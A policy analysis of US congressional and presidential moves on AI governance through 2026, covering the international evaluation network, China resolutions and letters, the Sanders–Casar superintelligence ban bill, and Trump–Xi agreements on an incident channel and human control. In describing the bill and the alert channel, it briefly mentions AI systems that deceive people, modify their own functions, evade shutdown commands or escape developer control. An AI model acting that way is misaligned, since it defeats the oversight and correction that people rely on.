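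GovAI replied that it knew of the request and would cooperate with the authorities if required. It called itself "a strictly independent organisation" (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*). The Justice Department and NIST did not immediately comment when FedScoop asked them to for *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The following year the Commerce Department turned away from AI safety, in line with what Cruz wanted, but the change of president explains this at least as well as his letter does.

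### Does the network spread American standards or foreign rules?

Supporters of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can cite its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026. The guide is for outside testers who run ready-made tests on models and have a computer mark the answers. It builds on existing guides, most prominently the American NIST AI 800-2, which also informed its three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable.

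This is useful to American companies. A developer that has prepared for NIST's kind of test can expect testers in Singapore or Paris to work in a similar way, and may not have to pay for a completely different set of tests in each country. Marcus made a similar argument about cost in May 2023.

The case against begins with the members of the network that also regulate AI. The EU's AI Office helped run the cyberattack tests in 2025 and is also responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, many of which are American. If CAISI helps improve the network's methods, it may be helping European officials build cases against American companies. The new guide also mentions the EU's code of practice for such models, in a footnote on what makes an evaluation valid.

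But the EU would enforce its law with or without the network, and it would need some way of testing models. An American company is probably better off if Americans help develop that method. The guide also leaves out the parts of testing that are most like regulation, which are interpreting results, testing a model's safeguards and measuring whether a model tends to misbehave. A government that wants to ban a model for scoring too high on a cyberattack test has to choose the limit itself.

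Foreign methods could still enter American law if Congress ever required outside audits of frontier models, as Bengio and others had asked. Officials would look for an existing method, and the network's guide would be available. But Congress would have voted for the audits and could tell NIST which method to use, so Cruz's objection that unelected officials were importing foreign rules would be much weaker.

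Both sides may also overstate how much American membership matters. In the 2025 cyberattack tests, other countries used CAISI's code although CAISI did not take part. American methods can evidently spread because they are good and free to copy. The United States has more to lose by staying out of the drafting of future guides, since it would then have to accept what the other countries write or publish a rival version.

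### American participation in 2026

The United States has remained a member of the network under President Trump. American representatives attended its meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, although their institute did not take part in the joint test published there. The network met again in Seoul a year later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the United States among the network's ten members.

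The United States has a smaller role in the network than it did at the start. It was the network's chair in 2024, and Britain is now the coordinator. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on an open question in testing to accompany the Seoul meeting. The most notable American contribution is NIST AI 800-2, which NIST wrote for its own purposes.

The members next plan to agree on good practice for testing agents. CAISI has relevant experience, including its work on Cybench, but the other nine members have already run a large exercise on agents without CAISI.

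## Calls for an agreement with China: resolutions, letters and a bill

China is not in the international network or the coalition in the Future of AI Innovation Act, although Bengio had wanted the United States to approach it first. Members of Congress addressed relations with China more directly between November 2025 and September 2026, in two simple resolutions, two letters and a bill. Senators of both parties sponsored the resolutions, which are about staying ahead of China. Only Democrats signed the letters, in which they asked for talks or an agreement. The bill would ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, and would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. It came from two progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

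### Two resolutions on staying ahead

The earlier resolution is the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 490* (2025), which Senator Christopher Coons, a Democrat, submitted on 6 November 2025. The printed text lists three other sponsors, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick. *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), from Coons's office, also lists the Republican Roger Wicker and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, which would make three senators from each party.

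The sponsors call American primacy in AI "a national imperative" and applaud the government for keeping advanced chips from China. They want American companies to have priority in buying the best chips. They describe China's efforts to catch up and to spread its models worldwide as "a clear and imminent threat". Allies appear mostly as customers for American chips, cloud services and models. Nothing in the text concerns AI safety or cooperation with other countries to reduce the risks of AI.

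In one clause, the sponsors insist that the most powerful supercomputers and the next generation of models "must be built in the United States and by United States companies". This is hard to reconcile with Bengio's plan for laboratories in several countries, because laboratories elsewhere would then depend on the United States for the systems they needed to study.

The sponsors also cite facts about chips that could support the case for an agreement. They write that American companies produce 43 to 120 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that even leading Chinese firms train their models on American chips. If so, the United States has a strong bargaining position. Its officials could also estimate from chip sales how much AI China can train, though smuggling, which the sponsors mention, would make the estimate less reliable. Altman had made a similar point about chips in 2023,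 but the senators concluded only that the United States should keep withholding chips from China.

Coons also led the second resolution, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Resolution 716* (2026), which he submitted on 30 April 2026. Its seven Democratic sponsors are Coons, Shaheen, Tim Kaine, Patty Murray, Andy Kim, Tammy Duckworth and Elissa Slotkin. Its nine Republican sponsors are Pete Ricketts, Ted Cruz, Todd Young, Wicker, McCormick, Bernie Moreno, John Curtis, Jim Banks and Thom Tillis. Young and Cruz agreed on this resolution about China even though they had been on opposite sides in 2024 over the Future of AI Innovation Act, which dealt with an American testing institute.

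This resolution covers China policy as a whole, including Taiwan, trade and human rights, with little on AI. The sponsors want the United States to "dominate" AI and other basic technologies. In its announcement, *Senators Coons, Ricketts, 14 colleagues introduce bipartisan resolution highlighting Chinese threat* (2026), Coons's office softened this to maintaining American leadership. Like the first resolution, this one contains nothing on AI safety cooperation.

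Another clause bears on shared evaluation standards. The sponsors want the United States to reduce China's influence in international standards bodies so that those bodies don't adopt rules that disadvantage Americans or their partners. This doesn't rule out a common safety test that both governments want, but these senators would probably challenge an American official who accepted a Chinese draft of one.

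Coons linked the resolution to a coming US–China summit and warned that the United States could not "give away the store" in return for "fig leaves". A senator could share that concern and still support an agreement on better terms. Coons had shown interest in an international body for AI in May 2023.

The Senate referred both resolutions to its Committee on Foreign Relations. Either will lapse if it is still in committee when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

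### The September letters

Democrats who wanted AI on the agenda had little time before President Xi Jinping's meeting with President Trump, which was due to take place in Washington on 24 September 2026. They could send a letter in days, while a new resolution would have had to get through a Republican-majority committee.

On 18 September, Representatives Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Meeks is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), summarized the request as a sustained dialogue with four aims:

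- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a permanent channel for handling AI emergencies and reporting anomalous events
- measures against the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- dialogue between American and Chinese researchers on safety.

The crisis channel is probably the easiest of the four to set up, because neither government would have to limit what its companies build, and each would gain from an early warning if the other lost control of a system. The signatories wrote that the two countries had no reliable way to tell each other about such risks. Red lines would take longer, because the governments would first have to agree on what to forbid and how to detect a breach.

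Five days later, Senator Chris Van Hollen and 16 other Democrats, just over a third of the 47 senators on the Democratic side, wrote to Trump himself. In the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, Senator Maria Cantwell's staff described the aim as a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. This could be a treaty or an executive agreement.

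The senators wanted the two presidents to discuss standards for development and testing, monitoring models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification" of any agreement. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. The pause was meant to help prevent the use of AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harm.

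The request for human control was partly about weapons. IANS reports that the senators were worried that the United States and China are adding AI to autonomous and unmanned military systems, and wanted people to keep meaningful control. Russell had suggested a narrower measure in 2023, a ban on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The senators' version would cover many more weapons, but both governments would give up more by agreeing to it, because their militaries use those weapons far more often than nuclear missiles.

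The senators went further on verification than the scientists had in 2023. In their letter, they compared the task to nuclear arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which produced agreements with ways to verify compliance. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with the IAEA, because missiles are easier to count than copies of a model. A pause in large training runs might be easier to check than rules on how models behave, but improvements to models already trained would be hard to detect.

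The senators also conceded that testing before release is voluntary in the United States, while China reportedly requires testing and registration for some AI applications. They were unsure how consistently China applies those rules. An American negotiator would struggle to demand that China require tests that American companies may skip. The senators therefore wanted Congress to keep working on domestic safeguards without waiting for an agreement.

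On the day of the planned summit, IANS had no response to report from the White House or the Chinese government. Trump had given his general view at the United Nations on 22 September, after the House letter and a day before the Senate one. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and again described AI as a race. The speech suggests that a pause had little chance, though it was not a response to either letter.

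In a 23 September statement quoted by Roll Call, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, also said the United States urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He didn't say who would inspect what, but inspections are closer to what the IAEA does than anything senators proposed at the 2023 hearings.

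Some legislators supported both competing with China and negotiating with it. Duckworth signed the Van Hollen letter five months after sponsoring the resolution on dominating AI. Cantwell signed it too, although the bill she and Young had reintroduced in February barred China from its coalition. Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips.

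In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains how these positions could fit together. He thinks both parties would vote for tighter export controls, which would strengthen the American position if the United States ever sought an AI treaty with China. This would work only if a president were willing to offer something in return, but the sponsors of S. Res. 490 present the controls as something to keep.

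### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar introduced it as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, the day of the Van Hollen letter. Between those dates, they changed the definition the ban depends on.

The first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and on AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a higher threshold, covering only AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

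The earlier wording would have covered AI that was only as capable as people. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the earlier definition might have banned Astra. The revised definition is still broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because it covers AI that exceeds people even slightly.

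Both versions contain a second test that does not depend on general intelligence. In the revised version, an AI also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that was very good at designing viruses but poor at everything else might qualify.

Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The list gives regulators something to look for before a superintelligence exists. Some of it resembles Russell's red lines, but Russell wanted to forbid actions, such as an AI system copying itself, while the bill would ban systems for their abilities. Officials would have to test for each ability to enforce the ban,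 and a broad reading of "deceive" could cover models that people already use.

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Altman warned senators in 2023 that such a limit would need to change as methods became more efficient.

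Developers would have to give the department their plans before building an advanced model and get its approval before releasing the model to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. The department's staff would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. They would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

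A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action to dissolve it permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Bengio had also been willing to use criminal law but did not propose a sentence.

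### What the bill would do about other countries

In their release, the sponsors say the bill would make it American policy to "pursue international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. According to Roll Call, the new department would have to work with the State Department to seek agreements that ban superintelligence. The sponsors mention neither China nor a treaty in that passage of the release, so an executive agreement would be enough.

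Casar was more specific in public. Speaking in Washington in mid-September, he called for an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China" to accompany the pause, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he compared such agreements to those of the Cold War. Sanders wanted Trump to seek AI restrictions with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call.

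A president could comply with a duty to "pursue" agreements without concluding any, or could object to the duty itself, as presidents have done when other laws ordered them to negotiate. The domestic ban has a much stronger legal basis, because Congress can regulate American companies without other countries' agreement. If the bill passed and the talks failed, the ban would apply only to American developers.

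### Support and status

Landes lists the bill as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and reported in November that both versions were in committee. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who had also signed the House letter, called that month for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. AI company employees who endorsed the bill as individuals include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

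At their press call, the sponsors said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won both chambers (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Democrats won both, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. Wiblin believes an AI bill of some kind could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. He expects winning enough votes to override a veto would be very hard, or would mean weakening the rules until they were not much use. A ban backed by 20-year sentences would presumably be among the first provisions cut.

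### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Several critics object to the definition. In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argued that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent, so a broad ban would stop AI from improving altogether. He prefers enforcing existing laws against conduct such as fraud and hacking. Raus wrote before the sponsors published the revised definition, which is clearer but still leaves officials to decide which domains count. Russell had conceded the same difficulty in 2023. The list of precursor abilities helps more, because officials can already test for some of them. Relying on existing laws is a weak defense against the danger that worries the sponsors, because prosecution comes after the damage.

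Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank for which Omaar wrote in 2023, objects to the benefits the country would give up. In a statement from ITIF (2026), he argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he too expects medical breakthroughs from the technology. This answers part of the objection, because researchers could keep using models below the limit. But the more capable systems Castro was talking about would have to wait until a new department had staff and rules, and the sponsors' summaries set no date for that.

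A commentator in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* took the dangers seriously but feared that politicians would misuse the department, whose officials would decide which advanced systems could go ahead. The sponsors' advisory board would bring in scientific expertise, but it would only advise. The department could also be too lenient, a risk this critic doesn't emphasize. A president can normally replace a cabinet secretary at will, so a president who wanted superintelligence could appoint someone to write lenient rules and end the pause. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for an independent oversight body, which would be less exposed to this risk.

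The sponsors' opponents also say that limits at home would help China, and Raus expects China to ignore any international rules. Casar argues that a pause would show China the United States was serious about a deal. He adds that it would also slow Chinese developers, because they train their models on American ones. The second argument is strong only while Chinese developers need American models to make progress.

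Some in the technology industry accept the idea of a pause but want an international agreement first. According to Roll Call, Casar answered that companies in no other industry rely on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. That is a good case for binding rules, but it doesn't settle whether the United States should adopt them before other countries do. Under the more cautious approach in the Van Hollen letter, domestic safeguards would go ahead and only the pause would be mutual.

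Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for AI legislation on 30 November. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He suggested slowing it down instead, with mandatory risk assessments, a government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported Casar's response that blog posts were nice but laws were better. This misses the actual disagreement, since Amodei was proposing a law. They disagree over whether superintelligence can be built safely. Amodei believes it can, while the sponsors would prohibit any attempt to build it.

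Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the ban, although he had called in early September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. He credited the sponsors with taking the risks seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Sanders replied to those who found the idea alarmist that he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be asleep at the wheel.

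### Resemblances to the scientists' requests

| What a scientist asked for in 2023 | Nearest request in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A minimum safety standard for all countries (Bengio) | Shared US–Chinese standards (both letters) |
| Red lines for AI behaviour (Russell) | Shared red lines (House letter); a ban on precursor characteristics (bill) |
| A worldwide treaty on AI safety (Bengio) | A formal US–Chinese agreement (Senate letter); agreements to ban superintelligence (bill) |
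| A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions (Russell) | Human control over autonomous systems (Senate letter) |
| An international research effort (Russell) | Dialogue between American and Chinese researchers (House letter) |
| A UN agency akin to the IAEA (Bengio) | Basic inspections (Khanna's statement) |
| A cabinet-level organization for AI (Marcus) | A Department of Artificial Intelligence (bill) |

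The Van Hollen letter most resembles Bengio's proposals in the order of its steps. Like Bengio, the senators accepted that many countries would have to cooperate but wanted to start with China. They expected whatever the US and China agreed on to become a global standard. They could have arrived at this approach without reading Bengio, since Xi was about to visit Washington.

A dialogue matches Russell's proposal less closely on research. He wanted an organization that would fund and coordinate safety research in many countries, while a dialogue needs no laboratory or shared budget. A dialogue would be cheaper and more likely to continue through a dispute between the governments, but it might produce little beyond meetings.

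In the release for the September bill, Sanders refers to scientists only as a group. That March, he had named two of the 2023 witnesses, Bengio and Russell, in support of a different bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the two were among more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders who signed an open letter in 2023. The signatories wanted AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter is closer to Sanders's bills than the treaty, laboratories and UN agency that Bengio proposed to the Senate.

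## Agreements and talks that presidents pursued without Congress

The Democrats who wrote to the administration in September 2026 asked for things a president can do alone. Since 2024, Presidents Biden and Trump have held talks with China on AI, made a joint statement with China on nuclear weapons and declined to back two international documents. None of these steps required a vote in Congress. Administrations can brief legislators in private, so it is hard to tell how much Congress knew beforehand. Members' requests, their public objections and the laws they passed are easier to trace.

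### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first formal talks on AI between their governments. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both treated the talks mainly as a matter of national security and technology governance. China seemed to see them more as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States, much as the two countries' climate talks had done. A government with that aim may continue talks that achieve little on AI, but it may also break them off over an unrelated dispute.

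The Geneva talks produced no joint statement. Officials could hold them with existing staff, so Congress did not need to authorize or fund anything. A later president could end such talks by not scheduling another round. After Trump returned to office, the two governments had to agree again to hold a dialogue.

Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, about nine weeks before leaving office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

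This is the closest any president has come to meeting one of Russell's requests, a ban on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But the two presidents affirmed a principle without promising any action or announcing a way to check compliance. Their wording also permits more than Russell's ban, which would give AI no part in the decision. A president who orders a launch on an AI system's advice has arguably kept human control of the decision.

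The United States gave up little in Lima. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reported that the Biden administration already held that a human should stay "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. In Lima, the United States gained a similar statement from China. The Lima statement is not legally binding, so a later president could disown it or stop repeating it.

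### The nuclear provision in the defence law

Five weeks after the Lima meeting, Biden signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, a defence law with a similar principle in section 1638. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with a "sense of Congress" clause that favours careful use of AI in strategic communications, early warning, military planning and the modelling of nuclear weapons. It then sets a US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of these safeguards is "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. Others concern how weapons systems work and how the military confirms that an order is genuine.

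The word "should" leaves the executive branch a lot of discretion, and Section 1638 doesn't assign any agency a task, set a penalty or provide money. But because both chambers passed it and the president signed it, a later president cannot repeal it without Congress.

Congress passed the provision after the Lima statement but had probably begun work on it earlier. The House passed its version of the defence bill in June 2024 and the Senate filed its own package in October, according to Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024). Committee leaders from both chambers published a compromise text on 7 December. *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) dates the final vote to 18 December, and AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2024) dates enactment to 23 December.

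In a report quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The Senate Drives a Nuclear Spending Spree*, a Senate committee wanted a review of nuclear safety to consider whether AI could help with early warning, planning and weapons modelling. The wording is nearly identical to the opening of section 1638. If the report accompanied that year's Senate bill, as seems likely, some of the section's language is older than the Lima statement. However, the quoted passage is about the benefits of AI, so it doesn't show when the clause on human action was drafted.

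*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the advocacy group Encode, gives a different origin for the provision. Encode says it helped develop key parts of the section with staff of both armed services committees, and led a coalition that included former defence officials and AI safety researchers. It names Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs as the measure's champions. Jacobs later helped lead the September 2026 House letter on China. Encode has an interest in claiming credit, but its account at least offers an explanation that doesn't depend on Biden and Xi, whom it doesn't mention. It also doesn't name any of the 2023 academic witnesses.

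Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described Section 1638 as a policy that Biden and Xi had both agreed on. The section overlaps with the Lima statement, but the statement is about who decides to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 presupposes that the president makes that decision, and protects the role of people in carrying it out. It also applies only to the United States and does not mention China.

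Even with these differences, section 1638 appears to be the closest match between an American law and an international commitment on AI, though there were few other candidates from the 118th Congress. Sokler and colleagues wrote that the AI provisions in this NDAA were the first that the 118th Congress had passed, and likely the only ones. The match also depended on the subject, since Congress could endorse human control of nuclear weapons without regulating AI companies.

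### Two refusals

In February 2025, the Trump administration refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit. About 60 countries, including China, backed the statement, but Britain also declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The statement was not legally binding, so neither signing nor refusing required a vote in Congress. A chamber that disagreed with the refusal could have passed a simple resolution supporting the statement.

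A year later the administration withheld American support from the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired. Governments had agreed to commission the first report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The reports review the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm, but do not recommend policies. They are probably the closest existing effort to the IPCC-style panel that Senator Coons had suggested.

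Opposition to regulation explains the Paris decision better than the decision not to back the report, because a government can accept a review of the evidence and still reject every rule that others propose based on it. The practical loss was limited because the report came out anyway, and congressional committees can use its findings or call Bengio to explain them. A later president could back the next edition without asking Congress.

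### A dialogue and an alert channel

Three months after the decision on the Safety Report, Trump visited Xi in Beijing. The two agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump's administration had turned down two documents backed by many countries, but he was willing to deal directly with China, which Bengio had wanted the United States to do first.

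On 20 September, just after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

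Two days earlier, the 29 House Democrats had asked for a permanent channel for AI emergencies. Their letter probably didn't prompt the proposal, because two days is very little time to prepare a negotiating position and the presidents had already agreed on a dialogue in May. But some members of Congress had publicly asked for the channel before the president agreed to it. The senators' letter came three days after Bessent's announcement.

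At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi approved the channel and set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The governments published nearly identical accounts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed human abilities. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

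The more important gap, Berkowitz reported, was that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A model that escapes its developer's control seems an obvious case, but a government might hesitate to report one if doing so revealed how capable the model was. A company might also not tell its own government in time. Congress could reduce this second problem, without any say in the diplomacy, by requiring developers to report serious incidents.

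The September announcement did not include the House Democrats' other requests, such as red lines. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes the industry analyst Paul Triolo as hoping that the dialogue could define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and biosecurity, but describes that as too much to expect from the next phase. It recommends regular meetings between technical experts from both governments, with no bargaining over concessions. Such meetings would probably be easier to sustain, but they would not restrict what either country's companies could build.

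The loudest congressional objections that week were about chips. At a news conference on 23 September, Senator Chuck Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away American export controls, which the White House disputed. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress should set policy on AI exports by law rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Her argument is about Congress's authority over trade and is not a case against an alert channel. An administration that wants such a channel to last has some reason to keep it separate from chip sales, as Bessent did.

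### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging testing practices would have been a small step toward the shared evaluation standards Bengio had asked for.

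VOA (2026) reported the week the leaders arrived that the emergency channel was not yet operational. Sources had told Reuters that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. That may be enough when the officials know each other and the problem develops slowly, but it would be harder to rely on if a model were spreading through computer networks at night. Public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

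Bessent reported a different result on 20 November, when he told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention incident warnings or testing methods. China's account was general, with Xi calling for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

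Bessent announced that he expected an exchange of testing methods, but no result has been published, and nothing confirms that the channel has opened since mid-November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The military understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima statement, and it resembles the human control of autonomous systems that the Democratic senators had asked for in September. But it has a weaker basis, since it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also described it inconsistently, first referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a drone might still choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation.

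TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. Congress could write its own limits for American forces into a later NDAA, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2024. Until it does, a later president can drop the understanding without formally withdrawing from anything. A president could also let the alert channel lapse by assigning nobody to run it.

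### A declaration with nine partners

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All these countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

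The declaration concerns the security of the supplies and infrastructure that AI depends on. According to VOA, the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and protect the ports, energy systems and networks that the industry needs. Better protection against theft would help with Amodei's worry about stolen models. But neither area of work includes testing whether a model is safe, which five of the nine partners already do with the United States in the international network.

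The group looks much like the coalition in the Future of AI Innovation Act. Both bring together chosen partners, leave China out and aim to keep technology from rivals. The president formed the group while the bill was still in committee. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, but said the two governments were still in contact about the leaders' meeting.

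A later president could probably leave the declaration as easily as the talks with China, but Congress may make some of this cooperation more permanent. Roll Call reported in September that a package of amendments to the next NDAA included a bill led by Senator Pete Ricketts. The bill would require the Commerce and State Departments to work with allies to keep chipmaking equipment from adversaries. If an allied government did not adopt suitable controls, the United States would apply its own to that country's companies. The Dutch government, whose company ASML makes some of this equipment, has objected to the bill, and the Netherlands is not among the nine partners. If the bill becomes law, future presidents will have to keep pressing allies on export controls, but the dialogue with China will remain optional.

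## How rivalry with China shaped the reception

In September 2026, while the Trump administration was proposing an AI alert channel to China, Republican leaders in the House warned that limits on AI at home would help China win. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A few days later, Representative Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American developers and expect China to do the same, MeriTalk reported.

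Remarks like these belong to a longer argument:

- Limits on AI slow American companies.
- China will not limit its own companies.
- The country that leads in AI gains a lasting advantage.
- Nobody can check whether China keeps its promises.
- The United States should therefore not bind itself.

Few legislators make the whole argument. Speaker Johnson warned about American speed, Guthrie warned about how China would respond, and others in both parties made the remaining points.

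### Do limits slow American companies?

At a June 2025 hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that safety and speed seemed to him to be "conflicting values" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, official transcript, 2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that he had seen no trade-off so far. He said carmakers had sold more cars by competing on airbags and seat belts, and AI companies could do the same. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, agreed with Johnson. His greater worry was that Americans would move too slowly because they were thinking about everything that could go wrong.

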